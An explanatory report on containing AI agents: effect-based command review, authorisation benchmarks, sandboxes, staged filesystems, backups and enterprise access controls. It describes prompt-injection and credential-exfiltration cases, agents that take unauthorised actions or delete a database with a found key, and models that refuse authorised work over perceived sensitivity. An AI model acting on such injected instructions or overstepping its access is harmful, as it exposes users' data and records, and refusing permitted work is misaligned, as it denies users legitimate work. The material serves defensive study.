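Auto mode's reviewer can assess a script that the agent wrote during the session, because the script's text is in the agent's tool calls. It has much less information when a command such as `python3 setup.py` runs code already on the disk.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes running the command first and judging its effects. Its system, Caper, saves a snapshot of the agent's isolated environment, then runs the command there with the network disconnected. It records which files changed, which passwords or keys the command read, and which addresses it tried to contact. A model compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If it approves, Caper keeps the changes and gives the agent the output. If it refuses, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

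In one test, a user asked for a database update with the command `make migrate`, which also deleted three tables. Caper reported that the database had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the reviewer rejected the command. The agent then read the update script, made a backup and ran only the part the user needed.

The researchers tested Caper on two sets of tasks. SABER has 682 development requests that can lead to harm such as a leaked password or lost data. YoloFS-Ext has 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a harmful tool. It also has 102 "safe twins" with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so blocking one is always an error.

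| Approval system | SABER tasks ending in harm | YoloFS-Ext tasks ending in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | n/a |
| Claude Code auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper in the researchers' harness | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The researchers used an OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, as the reviewer in auto mode, so the auto mode row is not the error rate of Anthropic's product. Caper used the same reviewing model and the same agent, so the comparison inside Claude Code is still a fair test of how much it helps to observe an action's effects.

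Stricter judgement alone reduced harm on YoloFS-Ext but blocked most of the safe twins. When Caper's reviewer read the full conversation but no report of effects, harm fell to 17.6%, and it blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. Asking the model to predict the effects cut harm further, to 3.9%, but blocked just as many twins. With a report of the observed effects, the reviewer no longer had to guess, and wrong blocks fell to 1.0%. When a weaker model was the reviewer, however, a third of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm even with the report, slightly more than without it.

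Caper added only about half a second to an approved command and a second and a half to a refused one, on top of roughly three seconds for the model's decision. The larger limitation is that Caper can only try out commands whose effects stay inside the isolated environment. It cannot recall an email or restore a record on a remote server, so it disconnects the network first. For a request such as the one that deleted PocketOS's database, the reviewer would see only an attempted connection and would have to infer what the request would have done.

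Wu and colleagues ran each task only once, and neither set includes an attacker who adapts to Caper. They left out Codex because its reviewer by default handles only requests that go beyond the workspace, so most of the harmful commands in these tests would not have reached it.

### Whether agents can judge their own authority

An agent that could tell what it was allowed to do would not need a separate reviewer. *SUDOBENCH* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability with 135 pairs of office tasks. The two tasks in each pair have the same request and documents, but the agent has authority for only one. To pass, it must carry out the authorised task and refuse the other, so an agent that always refuses scores zero.

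In one pair, a user asks the agent to complete the action items in a memo with an instruction to email a client's contact list to a colleague. A label from the harness identifies the memo's author as a verified staff member in the authorised version, while the author in the other version is an unverified outsider. Other pairs vary the user's list of permitted actions.

The researchers tested ten models in April and May 2026. Without labels or lists of permissions, the models passed 5.8% of pairs, mostly by chance, since the two tasks then look identical to them. They carried out both tasks in 55% of pairs, which is more informative than the pass rate. Four agent programs that the researchers inspected have roughly the same setup, giving the model neither the user's permissions nor a reliable identity for the sender.

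With both kinds of information, the models passed 49% of pairs. They refused 86% of the unauthorised requests, up from 40%, but still failed to complete more than a third of the authorised ones. Some refused because the file seemed sensitive, even though the user had permission to use it. Grok 4.20 completed 79% of authorised requests but refused only 32% of unauthorised ones, while GPT-5.4 and three other models refused nearly all unauthorised requests but completed only between 33% and 61% of authorised ones.

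Siu and colleagues then calculated what the pass rate would be if the harness blocked every unauthorised call. It rose only to 63%, because blocking calls can't make the model take an authorised action it failed to take. They conclude that authorisation checks belong in the harness. Ordinary code can do these checks when the answer is in a list of permissions. They are harder when the answer depends on who wrote the text that prompted the action, because the harness would have to track how that text influenced the model. The scenarios were short and artificial, and newer models may score higher, but an agent that both takes unauthorised actions and fails to take authorised ones is a poor judge of its own permissions.

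### What a miss can reach

Automated review reduces the number of harmful actions that run, but it does not limit what each one can do. An approved command runs with the user's full access and any credentials it can find, unless a separate sandbox confines it.

Chen and colleagues measured the effect of a reviewing model in Gemini CLI, where one can be added to each mode. In the most permissive mode, called Yolo, 552 of their 599 outcomes were possible without the reviewer, and all 552 remained possible with it. However, the number that the agent could cause alone fell from 545 to 11. With the reviewer, a harmful outcome therefore usually required a mistake by the reviewer as well as one by the agent.

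If the agent in the earlier example tries to delete everything it can reach, its account can change 200,000 files, and the reviewer misses 17% of such attempts, the expected loss from one attempt is 34,000 files and the worst case is all 200,000. With no reviewer but access to only 500 files, the agent can delete at most 500. The chance of at least one miss also grows with repeated attempts, reaching 84% if an agent overreaches ten times over several months and each attempt has an independent 17% chance of getting through.

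Auto mode may also lead agents to propose more dangerous commands, because they can work for hours without waiting for anybody. Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise customers who use it produce about 25% more proposed code changes. The increase probably doesn't cancel the benefit for people who approve most prompts without reading them. In the study of testers, people missed 86% of dangerous commands and the reviewer missed 11%, so an agent would have to propose about eight times as many dangerous commands before more got past the reviewer than now get past people.

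Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every request carefully. It still recommends that people review important changes to production systems themselves, and at launch it advised using auto mode in isolated environments. If an agent can find a key that can delete a company's live database, a better reviewer makes the deletion less likely. But the company can lower the maximum loss only by limiting what the key can do, keeping it away from the agent, or making the deletion reversible.

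## Sandboxes, staged changes and undo

A user can limit the damage an agent does without reviewing each action. The user can run the agent's commands in a sandbox, keep its changes separate from the real files until someone accepts them, or store old copies where the agent can't delete them.

### How a sandbox restricts a command

On Linux, Claude Code and Codex build their sandboxes with an open-source program called Bubblewrap. Bubblewrap starts a command with none of the disk's files visible, and the harness sets which folders to add and whether the command can write to them. For the reports job, it could add the system's programs as read-only and the Reports folder as writable. If the agent wrote a faulty script that tried to delete the user's photographs, the script would not find them. Bubblewrap can also give the command a private network with no outside connection.

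The protection depends entirely on what the harness adds to the sandbox. According to Bubblewrap's documentation, a command could use anything visible there to gain more access. For example, if the harness adds the channel that programs use to reach Linux's system services, a command can use one of those services to run a program outside the sandbox.

Landlock, a feature of the Linux kernel, leaves files where they are and refuses access to them. Cursor was using it when Zhong and colleagues compared harnesses. A process lists the kinds of access to restrict, adds rules for what to allow, and then applies the rules to itself (Salaün, 2026, *Landlock*). One of Salaün's examples lets a program read and run files in one system folder and connect to port 443, which encrypted websites use. Every program the process starts inherits the same limits, so a script can't escape them by launching another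 program.

A port rule doesn't limit the destination, so a program allowed to use port 443 could send a stolen file to any website. Emptying a file counts as a different action from writing to it, so if the sandbox rules restrict only writing, a program can still erase everything in a file.

### Why the limits are hard to loosen

Once a process has applied Landlock rules to itself, it can add restrictions but never remove them. This stops a hostile program from lifting its own limits. However, if a running command turns out to need another folder, the harness can't grant access and has to restart the command under new rules. Bubblewrap has a similar problem because it fixes the view of the disk at launch. Zhong and colleagues note that some other tools can add a folder to a running sandbox, but that removing it again is difficult.

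When a command tries to open a file, these mechanisms also have to allow or refuse it at once under the existing rules, without waiting for approval. Somebody therefore has to predict what access the agent will need.

In *Landlock supervise*, Wang (2025) proposed changing Landlock so that a person could answer permission requests while a program runs. Wang (2026) reported in October that Linux still had no interface designed for this, although version 7.2 of the kernel includes the first of the proposed extensions. Wang also wrote libturnstile, a library that does something similar by combining older kernel features.

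### What Claude Code and Codex restrict

The table compares the usual settings, according to Anthropic, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and OpenAI's *Sandbox*.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| On by default | No | Yes |
| Where commands can write | The working folder and a temporary folder | The workspace, except Git's history and Codex's own settings |
| What commands can read | Almost the whole computer, including files of credentials | Files generally, unless the user blocks some |
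| Network | No sites until someone approves them, except in bypassPermissions mode | Off |
| When the sandbox blocks a command | The agent may propose running it outside | The agent can request approval to go further |
| Ordinary Windows, without WSL2 | Not available | Available |

With its sandbox on, Claude Code can run most shell commands without asking for permission. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that this cut permission prompts by 84%. The figure measures convenience rather than harm, but it shows how much routine work an agent can do inside a sandbox.

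A boundary can also stop an action that a reviewer would have no reason to question. In an exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like ordinary setup instructions. One step told the agent to send the employee's cloud-service credentials to an outside address, and the agent did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The request came from the user, so it did not look like an attack. Claude Code's default sandbox lets commands read such credentials, so stopping the leak would have depended on the sandbox's block on unfamiliar addresses.

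The sandbox in Claude Code has gaps that a user might not expect. It covers shell commands but not the built-in file and web tools, which follow the ordinary permission rules. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it unless the user has changed a setting. An old approval can also let a command run outside the sandbox. If the user once chose "don't ask again" for `curl`, a program that transfers data over the network, and the sandbox blocks a `curl` command, the agent can retry it outside without a prompt. Anthropic offers a strict mode that turns off these retries.

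### Too tight and too loose

A sandbox blocks some legitimate work. Docker doesn't run in Claude Code's sandbox, and most database programs can't connect even to an approved address. On a Mac, Git can't reach a server through SSH, a common way of logging in to other computers. The reports that Zhong and colleagues collected also include failed software builds and blocked access to graphics processors. After enough of these failures, people turn the sandbox off.

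A user can instead exempt particular commands from the sandbox, but an exemption may allow more than the user expects. If a user exempts a script in the project folder, the agent can rewrite the script and then run it with the user's full access. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes settings for the company's own staff that require the sandbox, permit expected network destinations, and ask for approval of unfamiliar ones.

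The sandbox also doesn't protect the files inside it. An agent confined to the Reports folder can still delete all three hundred reports. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, partly addresses this with a folder setting that lets the agent read and write files but not delete them, though the agent could still overwrite a report with nonsense.

Files inside a sandbox can also leak through an address that the agent needs. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can access only the folders the user selects. An outside researcher showed that a file in such a folder could contain hidden instructions and an attacker's key for Anthropic's service. The agent read other files in the folder and uploaded them to the attacker's account. The network filter allowed the upload because Cowork needs to contact Anthropic. Anthropic now rejects requests from the virtual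 machine that use any key but its own. Approving an address gives the agent access to everything the service there can do, which may be far more than the user intended.

### How YoloFS holds changes apart

Zhong and colleagues designed YoloFS, a Linux filesystem that sits between an agent's commands and the disk. It is meant to protect files the agent is allowed to change, and it works with Claude Code, Copilot and Gemini CLI.

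When the agent edits a file, YoloFS copies the file to a separate store and changes the copy. If the agent deletes a file, YoloFS records the deletion but leaves the real file alone. The agent sees the folder as if all its changes had taken effect. At the end of the session, the user sees which files the agent added, changed, renamed or deleted, and either commits the changes to the real folder or discards them. The agent can't commit its own changes.

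YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files the command changed. As with Caper, a command is judged after it has run, when its effects are visible. If the agent sees an unexpected deletion, it can go back to an earlier snapshot and try something else. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes, so the user can see what went wrong and the agent can return to them if going back was a mistake.

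None of this helps once a program has read a secret, so YoloFS also controls access by path. The user can allow everything in a folder, make it read-only, block it, or have YoloFS ask before any access or only before writing. When YoloFS needs to ask, it pauses the program and shows the user the path, the operation and the program's name. The program continues after the user answers. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS refuses access.

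Suppose an agent runs `cargo build` to build a Rust program that depends on a malicious package. YoloFS lets the command start without a prompt. The package's script then tries to read the user's private SSH key, which could let an attacker log in to other computers as the user. The key is in the home directory, where YoloFS requires the user's permission by default, so it pauses the script and prompts the user about that file. If the user refuses, the script doesn't receive the key.

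Meanwhile, YoloFS holds back all the script's changes. When the command finishes, the agent sees the refused access and the list of changes, and recognises the attack. It then returns to the snapshot from before the build and tries a different package. The user reviews the remaining changes at the end.

A request to read a private key during a build is much easier to refuse than a prompt that shows only `cargo build`. The user can save the answer as a rule for later sessions. Like any standing permission, this rule can become outdated, but it names a file or folder instead of a command, so it applies to any program that tries to open the file.

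The example works because the key is outside the project. YoloFS normally lets the agent use project files freely, so the same script could read a password from the project's `.env` file unless the user had blocked that file. YoloFS also does not control the network, so a sandbox or other filter would need to stop the script from sending the password out.

### How well it worked

Zhong and colleagues first tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly did damage. In one, a program that was supposed to check code for faults also deleted source files. Some commands were readable scripts, while others were compiled programs whose code the agent could not easily read.

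Claude Code with YoloFS noticed and undid the damage in 8 of the 11 tasks. Without YoloFS, it let the damage happen in 10 and asked the user about the remaining one. Codex asked the user in all 11 because its sandbox had blocked the commands, but it did not mention the hidden damage in its prompts.

In the three tasks that Claude Code with YoloFS did not correct, the damage looked like part of the job. One script copied a program's source code to another folder and then deleted the original. The agent noticed the deletion but took it for a normal step in releasing software. YoloFS still held the changes back, so a user could have rejected them. But no real user took part, and people often approve actions that look plausible. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so an unexpected change was easier to spot than it would be among thousands of files.

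The second test used 112 ordinary tasks, such as copying or deleting one file. An automatic driver stood in for the user, approving every request and choosing "don't ask again" where it could.

| Agent | Tasks completed correctly | User interactions per task | Tool calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 | 1.8 |
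| Copilot CLI | 96% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 | 2.9 |

YoloFS more than halved the interactions in Claude Code without making it less successful. All of its questions concerned files outside the project. Codex asked as few questions but made more tool calls, because it often tried a command inside the sandbox, failed, and reran it outside.

Zhong and colleagues counted an interaction only when the agent could not continue without the user, so they didn't count the final review, which could take a while if the agent had changed three hundred reports. They ran Claude Code with its ordinary prompts, so the test doesn't compare YoloFS with auto mode.

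YoloFS read and wrote files at about the speed of an ordinary Linux filesystem. In a test based on real work on the Linux kernel, it took an extra 3.5 seconds to commit more than 100,000 files.

### Git, snapshots and backups

Most people don't have YoloFS, but other tools can also restore files after a mistake.

| Method | What it can restore | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Git, in the project folder | Versions the user has saved to Git | Misses unsaved and ignored files, and the agent may be able to delete the history |
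| Snapshots in the filesystems ZFS and Btrfs | Chosen folders, as they were at the time of the snapshot | Going back can also discard the user's own later work |
| YoloFS | File changes the user hasn't committed yet | Cannot undo a change after the user commits it |
| A backup outside the agent's reach | Everything the backup covers | Misses work done since the last backup |

How well Git protects files depends partly on the sandbox. Codex makes the `.git` folder read-only, so a sandboxed command can't destroy the history. Claude Code's sandbox protects only a few files there, mainly ones that could make Git run other programs, so a command could still delete saved versions. OpenAI advises users to save their work to Git before a task and often during it. At startup, Codex recommends read-only access for folders without version control, which would suit a folder of office documents better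 than letting the agent edit freely.

Snapshots in ZFS or Btrfs include files that Git ignores, but they don't separate the agent's changes from everybody else's. If a user writes a new report while the agent corrupts an old one, restoring the whole folder from an earlier snapshot loses the new report. Someone whose disk uses another filesystem would also have to move their files to ZFS or Btrfs first.

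The computing instructor behind the UT Austin slides lets his agent run almost any shell command because everything he cares about is saved to Git and uploaded to a server, and he reviews the changes. He tells students not to start with the same settings. His arrangement also requires that the agent can't erase the server's copy, but he blocks the usual command for overwriting it with only a text rule.

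A backup is outside the agent's reach only if no program or login available to the agent can delete it. PocketOS had backups, but the request that deleted its database also made them unavailable to the company. If a backup runs every night and is outside the agent's reach, a deletion can permanently destroy at most about a day's work, provided someone notices before the good backups expire. If a service keeps backups for 14 days and an agent's wrong figure goes unnoticed for a month, every remaining copy contains the wrong figure.

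An old copy doesn't guarantee a clean recovery either. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments with files, Git, a small database and three web browsers, recovery depended on what they had saved beforehand, what had changed since, and how they tried to restore it.

### What needs a decision beforehand

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) counts an edit to a local file as reversible if the system running the agent holds a recent snapshot, and a database change if the system can roll it back. Sending an email or posting in public is irreversible. Deleting a file can be reversible or irreversible, since the system can restore a local file from a snapshot but may be unable to restore one on somebody else's server.

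Whether an action can be undone affects when the user has to review it. If an agent moves a report to the wrong folder, the user can check the result afterwards and move it back. If the agent is about to email the report to a customer, the user has to catch any mistake before it is sent, because they can't undo the email.

A rough calculation shows why asking first is usually a waste of time for reversible actions. Let p be the chance that an action is harmful, c the share of harmful actions that a reviewer catches, L the loss that remains after recovery, and a the cost of asking. Asking first is worthwhile only if:

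p × c × L > a

Suppose one action in a thousand is harmful and a careful decision takes 33 seconds, as it did for Hossain and colleagues' volunteers. If undoing a mistake takes five minutes, even a perfect reviewer saves an average of only 0.3 seconds per action. If the mistake leaks a secret and causes 100 hours of work, a reviewer who catches 76% of harmful actions saves an average of 274 seconds per action. These numbers are illustrative, but the gap is so wide that they could be quite wrong and review would still be worth the time for leaks but not for mistakes that can be quickly undone.

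*Parallax* (2026) proposes requiring human approval only for irreversible effects outside the system, much as Wei and Xiong suggest. It also proposes saving enough information before any destructive action runs to reverse it. But it goes too far in claiming that no action within the system's control is truly irreversible, because a program's reading of a private key can't be undone.

Secrets can also be protected beforehand without a prompt. The user can block access to a secret permanently, or the harness can hide it from the agent. Claude Code can give sandboxed commands a placeholder instead of a password or key. When a command contacts an approved service, a separate program replaces the placeholder with the real value. An attacker who steals the placeholder gets nothing useful. But the agent can still use the key through that program, so hiding the key would not have prevented the PocketOS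 deletion if the agent had been allowed to contact Railway.

The harness also has to identify irreversible actions. Codex always prompts the user before using a connected tool whose own label marks it as destructive, so the protection depends on the label. Waghmare and Sufi compared the labels supplied with 481 tools to their own draft ratings and found differences for 118. Some of their ratings could be wrong, but if a destructive tool isn't labeled as such, a harness that relies on the label won't prompt the user. *L3M* (2026) describes a more cautious harness design that rates each tool by its least reversible possible action and treats shell commands as irreversible even in a sandbox with no network.

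Some effects outside the local machine can be partly undone. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) gives the example of an agent that rents a server from a cloud provider and then fails a later check. Restoring local files won't shut the server down, so the harness has to send the provider a second request to do that. This stops further charges, but it doesn't refund earlier ones or recall anything the server has already sent.

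The operator of the outside service can do more. Railway, for example, now waits 48 hours before deleting a volume at an agent's request, which gives the customer time to cancel.

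## What an enterprise has to decide about access to source systems

An enterprise can limit both what an agent does on an employee's computer and what its source systems accept from the agent. A source system holds an organisation's original records, such as a document store, a customer database or a ledger. Colleagues and customers rely on those records, so a mistake there spreads further than one on a laptop. The table lists what a company has to decide before an agent connects.

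| Decision | Main options | Effect on the damage from one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Which systems and folders | Named folders or tables, a whole system, or everything the employee can open | Sets how many records the agent can affect |
| Read, write or delete | Any combination | Reading allows leaks, writing allows false records, and deletion allows loss |
| Whose identity | The employee's, a shared service account's, or the agent's own | Sets whose rights limit the agent |
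| How long credentials last | One task, a session, or until someone cancels them | Sets how long a thief or a faulty agent can use them |
| Copy or query in place | A copy on the machine, or live requests to the system | A copy shields the original from changes but creates another place for a leak |
| Fresh approval | None, the user's, or the data owner's | May stop a harmful action, but does not limit one that gets approved |
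| Who may change the defaults | The employee, the system's owner, or an administrator | Determines whether the other limits stay in place |
| Logging and revocation | Under the employee's name or the agent's, with or without a quick way to stop it | Affects how long damage can build up |

### Which records, and what the agent may do with them

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) advises organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. It recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, adding access in stages, and withdrawing it after failures. Six national cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published the advice jointly in May 2026.

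Read literally, that advice rules out most work on a ledger or a customer database. Some companies allow much more. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes how Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, gave Claude Code to all 550 employees and connected it to Salesforce, Zendesk and Snowflake, which store customer records, support requests and bulk data. The account, which Anthropic published to promote auto mode, includes no error counts and doesn't specify which records the agents can change. It therefore shows that companies grant such access, but not that it is safe.

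Read-only access is the usual starting point. It protects records from corruption and deletion, but an agent that can read a customer database and send messages can still leak the whole database. An agent with write access can also enter a false figure, which people may act on for weeks before anyone notices. Few jobs require an agent to delete data. A company that forbids deletion also has to forbid every command with the same effect. In Kaya and colleagues' trials, the restricted database accounts could not delete a table but could still empty one.

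An enterprise also has to decide how much an agent may read. Suppose a payroll system lets an agent look up one salary to answer a question. If the agent repeats the request for all 5,000 employees, it has the whole payroll, even though every request passed its check. A cap of 20 records per task would limit the leak from one task to 20 salaries. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 89 sources and named two main unsolved problems: limiting this kind of accumulation and enforcing rules while an agent runs.

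### Whose identity the agent uses

The easiest choice is to let the agent act as the employee. The source system then applies the employee's existing permissions, and nobody has to write new ones. But those permissions are often much broader than the employee's job requires. In a document store, they can cover files that somebody shared with the whole company by mistake.

Microsoft's *What's New in Security & Compliance for SharePoint* lists common causes of oversharing in SharePoint, its document store. Someone makes a site public within the company or leaves the default sharing option set to everyone. A folder stops following its site's restrictions. An employee shares a file with "everyone except external users", a group that includes all staff. Files also lack the sensitivity labels that would trigger stricter rules.

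Before assistants, an employee could open an overshared file but had little reason to find it. An agent that searches the store for "salary plans" can return it in seconds without bypassing any permission. According to Petri's *Copilot Didn’t Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did*, the security vendor Concentric AI found in 2025 that 16% of business-critical data in the average Microsoft 365 customer's account was overshared. The vendor has an interest in a high figure. The figure also measures exposure, not how often an assistant has shown someone a file they should not have seen.

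A company can reduce the problem before it connects an agent. In August 2026, Microsoft began offering administrators a report that lists each item shared through its two "everyone" groups. Correcting the sharing settings on those items protects them from curious employees as well as from agents, but it doesn't keep an agent out of files that the employee needs and the agent does not.

A shared service account avoids using the employee's identity, but it can give the agent more access than any individual user has, because it has to cover what every user of the agent might need. Suppose Alice can open 40,000 documents and Bob can open 30,000, with 10,000 in common. If one agent serves them both, its account has to be able to open 60,000.

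| Identity | Documents the agent can open |
|---|---|
| Alice's account | 40,000 |
| One service account for Alice and Bob | 60,000 |
| The agent's own identity, limited to a 200-document task and to what Alice may open | 200 at most |

Bob can use the service account to read the 30,000 documents that only Alice may open, unless something else checks who is asking, so this is another case of the confused deputy. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a company that lets an agent write anywhere on its devices so the agent can install security updates. Somebody outside the IT group asks the agent to install an update and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because the system checks the agent's permissions, not those of the person who asked.

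Employees can create the same problem when they build agents for one another. In Microsoft's Copilot Studio, an agent can run on its maker's credentials, so colleagues who use it act with the maker's access. In July, Microsoft (2026) listed a feature in development that would stop people from sharing such agents. The company cited privilege escalation and unintended access as its reasons.

The third option gives the agent its own identity and records which person it is working for. The source system can then require both the agent and the person to have permission. The agencies recommend giving each agent a separate cryptographic identity, keeping a register of approved agents, and denying access to any agent or key that is not on it. *Back to the Future*, a post from NIST, the US standards institute, also calls for agents to have their own identifiers and credentials, bound to the user or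 system that operates them.

NIST points out that local agents are difficult to keep in a central register. They also normally run under the employee's account, so giving the agent a separate identity helps only if it cannot use the employee's saved logins.

### How long a credential works

According to NIST, long-lived keys are often the fastest way to get an agent running. But anyone who finds one can use it, as the agent at PocketOS did. Replacing a one-year key with a ten-minute credential reduces the time an attacker could use it from up to a year to at most ten minutes.

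The company can also bind a credential to a second, secret key that only the harness holds. Each request must then include proof that the sender has that key, so a stolen credential does not work on its own. This protects against theft but not against a mistake by the agent, because the harness also supplies the proof for the agent's harmful requests. A short expiry time has the same limitation, since a credential that lasts ten minutes still allows a deletion that takes nine seconds.

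Short-lived access achieves little if the source system reuses old permission decisions. The agencies describe a support agent whose system checks permissions at start-up and then reuses the results. An attacker who takes over a scheduling component can use the agent to reach customers' accounts, because the system doesn't check later requests. The agencies recommend checking each request and issuing credentials for high-impact actions only when the agent needs them.

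### Servers between the agent and the records

Agents often reach source systems through a tool server, a program that offers actions such as "find a customer" and passes the agent's requests to those systems. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. The server may hold its own credential for the source system, so a company also has to decide who may use the server.

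*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed servers that anyone can contact over the internet. The researchers collected 28,715 candidates from two search engines for internet-connected devices and sent each a standard opening message, and 7,973 responded as live tool servers.

| How the server identifies its callers | Servers | Share |
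|---|---|---|
| It does not | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| A fixed token or key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

A server in the first row lets any caller use its tools. Most of the open servers sampled were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data, so the 40.55% is not a count of exposed companies. But a company had meant one of them for internal use, and anyone who connected to it could query more than 5,000 customer records, including names, phone numbers and addresses.

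OAuth did not guarantee safety either. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth servers and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in total. In 96.6% of the servers, the flaws involved how new programs register with the server. Many could let an attacker take over a user's account. The researchers had to leave out 316 servers because of strict enterprise access controls, so the best-protected servers are probably underrepresented. The survey also can't cover servers that accept connections only from inside a company.

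A second study, *Exposed by Design* (2026), found that 380 of 414 audited servers lacked OAuth. In a larger group of 640 servers, it counted 687 tools that offered to run shell commands without authentication. An attacker can send commands to a server with such a tool without going through an agent, so the company's decisions about its own agents do little to protect it.

A company can route agents' requests to its tool servers through a proxy. According to Vorwerck, the business-software company Gusto uses one that inspects prompts and restricts tools. A proxy protects the servers only if they refuse requests that bypass it.

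### Copying records or querying them in place

If an agent has to compare last quarter's sales with the ledger, the company can copy the relevant rows to the employee's machine or let the agent query the ledger directly.

If the agent works on a copy, it can overwrite every row without changing the real accounts, unless something in the copy leads back to them, as the junctions did in the 48,000-file deletion. But the company has less control over who reads the data. If the employee changes teams, the company can block their next query to the ledger, but the copied rows stay on the laptop. The copy also needs its own deletion date, and synced folders or backups may duplicate it.

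Querying in place keeps the source system's checks in force and leaves fewer stray files. But it also gives the agent a live connection to the originals, so the choice between read and write access matters more. In either case, the rows go into the model's prompt, which is usually sent to a remote server, so the company also has to decide which model providers may receive them. A read-only query that returns only totals is a good compromise for many jobs, because the agent never receives the individual rows.

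Microsoft warns that connectors between SharePoint and other companies' AI tools can move data outside the customer's Microsoft environment for processing. Microsoft has a reason to stress this risk because it sells a competing assistant, but where a connector sends data matters for its own product too. Microsoft also offers a feature that keeps SharePoint permissions attached to a file after download, which would let a company withdraw access to the downloaded file. The feature would probably not cover a summary that the agent has already written elsewhere.

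### Who approves an action

The six agencies want system designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need human approval. They suggest requiring it for actions where a mistake could do serious harm, such as resetting systems, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. They would also hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

The choice of approver matters because an employee can confirm that they asked for a document but may not know whether they are supposed to have it. The team that owns the document can answer that. Asking the owner also helps when somebody has stolen the employee's login, since the thief would approve a request sent to the employee.

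Google's Beyond Zero design uses this distinction. In *Beyond Zero*, Valente and Zalewski (2026) argue that permission to use an application is too coarse when agents inherit employees' excessive access. Their system decides whether to allow each action on each resource. Fixed rules set the minimum restrictions, and a reasoning system can add more based on the person's job, the sensitivity of the data and recent behaviour.

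In the Beyond Zero example, an employee's agent called SalesGenie is allowed to read sales reports but tries to open a confidential strategy document in Google Drive. Under Google's older model, the check passes because the employee and the agent both have valid identities and devices. Beyond Zero finds that the employee works only on financial-services accounts in one region, while the document normally goes to the strategy and finance teams. The employee must confirm that they intended the request, and then the team that owns the document must approve it. If the employee fails these checks and a slower investigation finds signs of theft, the system restricts the employee's access.

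The design would catch some requests that ordinary permissions allow, but it relies on correct information about what people are working on. An employee who joined a project yesterday may look like an intruder. *Going Beyond Zero* (Adkins and Ramamoorthy, 2026) reports that early deployments inside Google improved the detection of access abuse, but gives no rates for missed attacks or wrongly blocked work. It describes adoption across the industry as early.

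Companies that use auto mode make their own exceptions. One Gusto engineer turns it off for work on production infrastructure and checks each tool call by hand. Garner's platform manager doesn't let it approve emails or Slack messages to other people. NIST compares excessive approval requests with attacks that flood people with login prompts until they approve one.

### Who may loosen the limits

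If employees can widen an agent's access themselves, the potential damage to the company depends on its least careful employee. But when only a central administrator can change access, employees may wait days for a harmless folder and start using their own logins instead. A workable division is for the system's owner to set the maximum access, an administrator to enforce it, and employees to choose anything narrower.

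The agent should have no part in deciding what it can access. The agencies advise against letting an agent change its own privileges, or pass authority to another agent without an expiry time and a record of who granted what. A company also has to watch for changes its suppliers make, such as Anthropic's decision in September to start new Enterprise sessions in auto mode.

A limit can also become too loose without anybody changing it. In another of the agencies' examples, a company gives a purchasing agent access to finance, email and contracts, and reviews its permissions only at launch. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool the agent uses, and can alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because the requests come from a trusted agent. A review every few months, or whenever somebody adds a tool, would let the company remove access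 the agent no longer needs.

### Logging and switching an agent off

If an agent uses Alice's account, the source system's log may show only that Alice deleted a record. Investigators then have to ask Alice, who may not know. A useful log identifies the agent, the person it acted for, the task, the record and the action. It should also distinguish reads from changes, because an agent reading 10,000 records requires a different response from an agent altering them.

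The agencies recommend running agents in an environment where they cannot write to the logs. Otherwise an agent could erase the evidence of its own mistake, or an attacker could have the agent erase evidence. The prompts and results in detailed logs can contain the same confidential data as the source system, so the company has to decide who may read the logs and when to delete them.

Revocation is simplest when the agent has its own credential, because the company can cancel it while the employee keeps working. With a shared service account, cancelling the key may stop every process that uses the account, which makes people hesitate during an emergency. The company may also have to close open connections, clear remembered decisions and find local copies.

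In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) again urged organisations to monitor agents and keep a way to interrupt or halt them. These measures can contain damage that builds up, such as when an agent alters one customer record after another, but not the damage from one destructive request like the one at PocketOS.

### What the official guidance leaves open

US standards for agents' identities are still at an early stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a February 2026 NIST paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues, consists mostly of questions. One is how to apply least privilege to an agent when nobody can fully predict the actions it will need. Another is whether a user may see a result the agent has combined from several sources. A third is how to produce logs that nobody can alter and that tie an agent's action to a human authorisation.

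The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a conference session on 10 November. NIST was still planning the project to demonstrate working solutions. In the meantime, it recommended existing standards such as OAuth, which can provide short-lived, narrowly scoped credentials.

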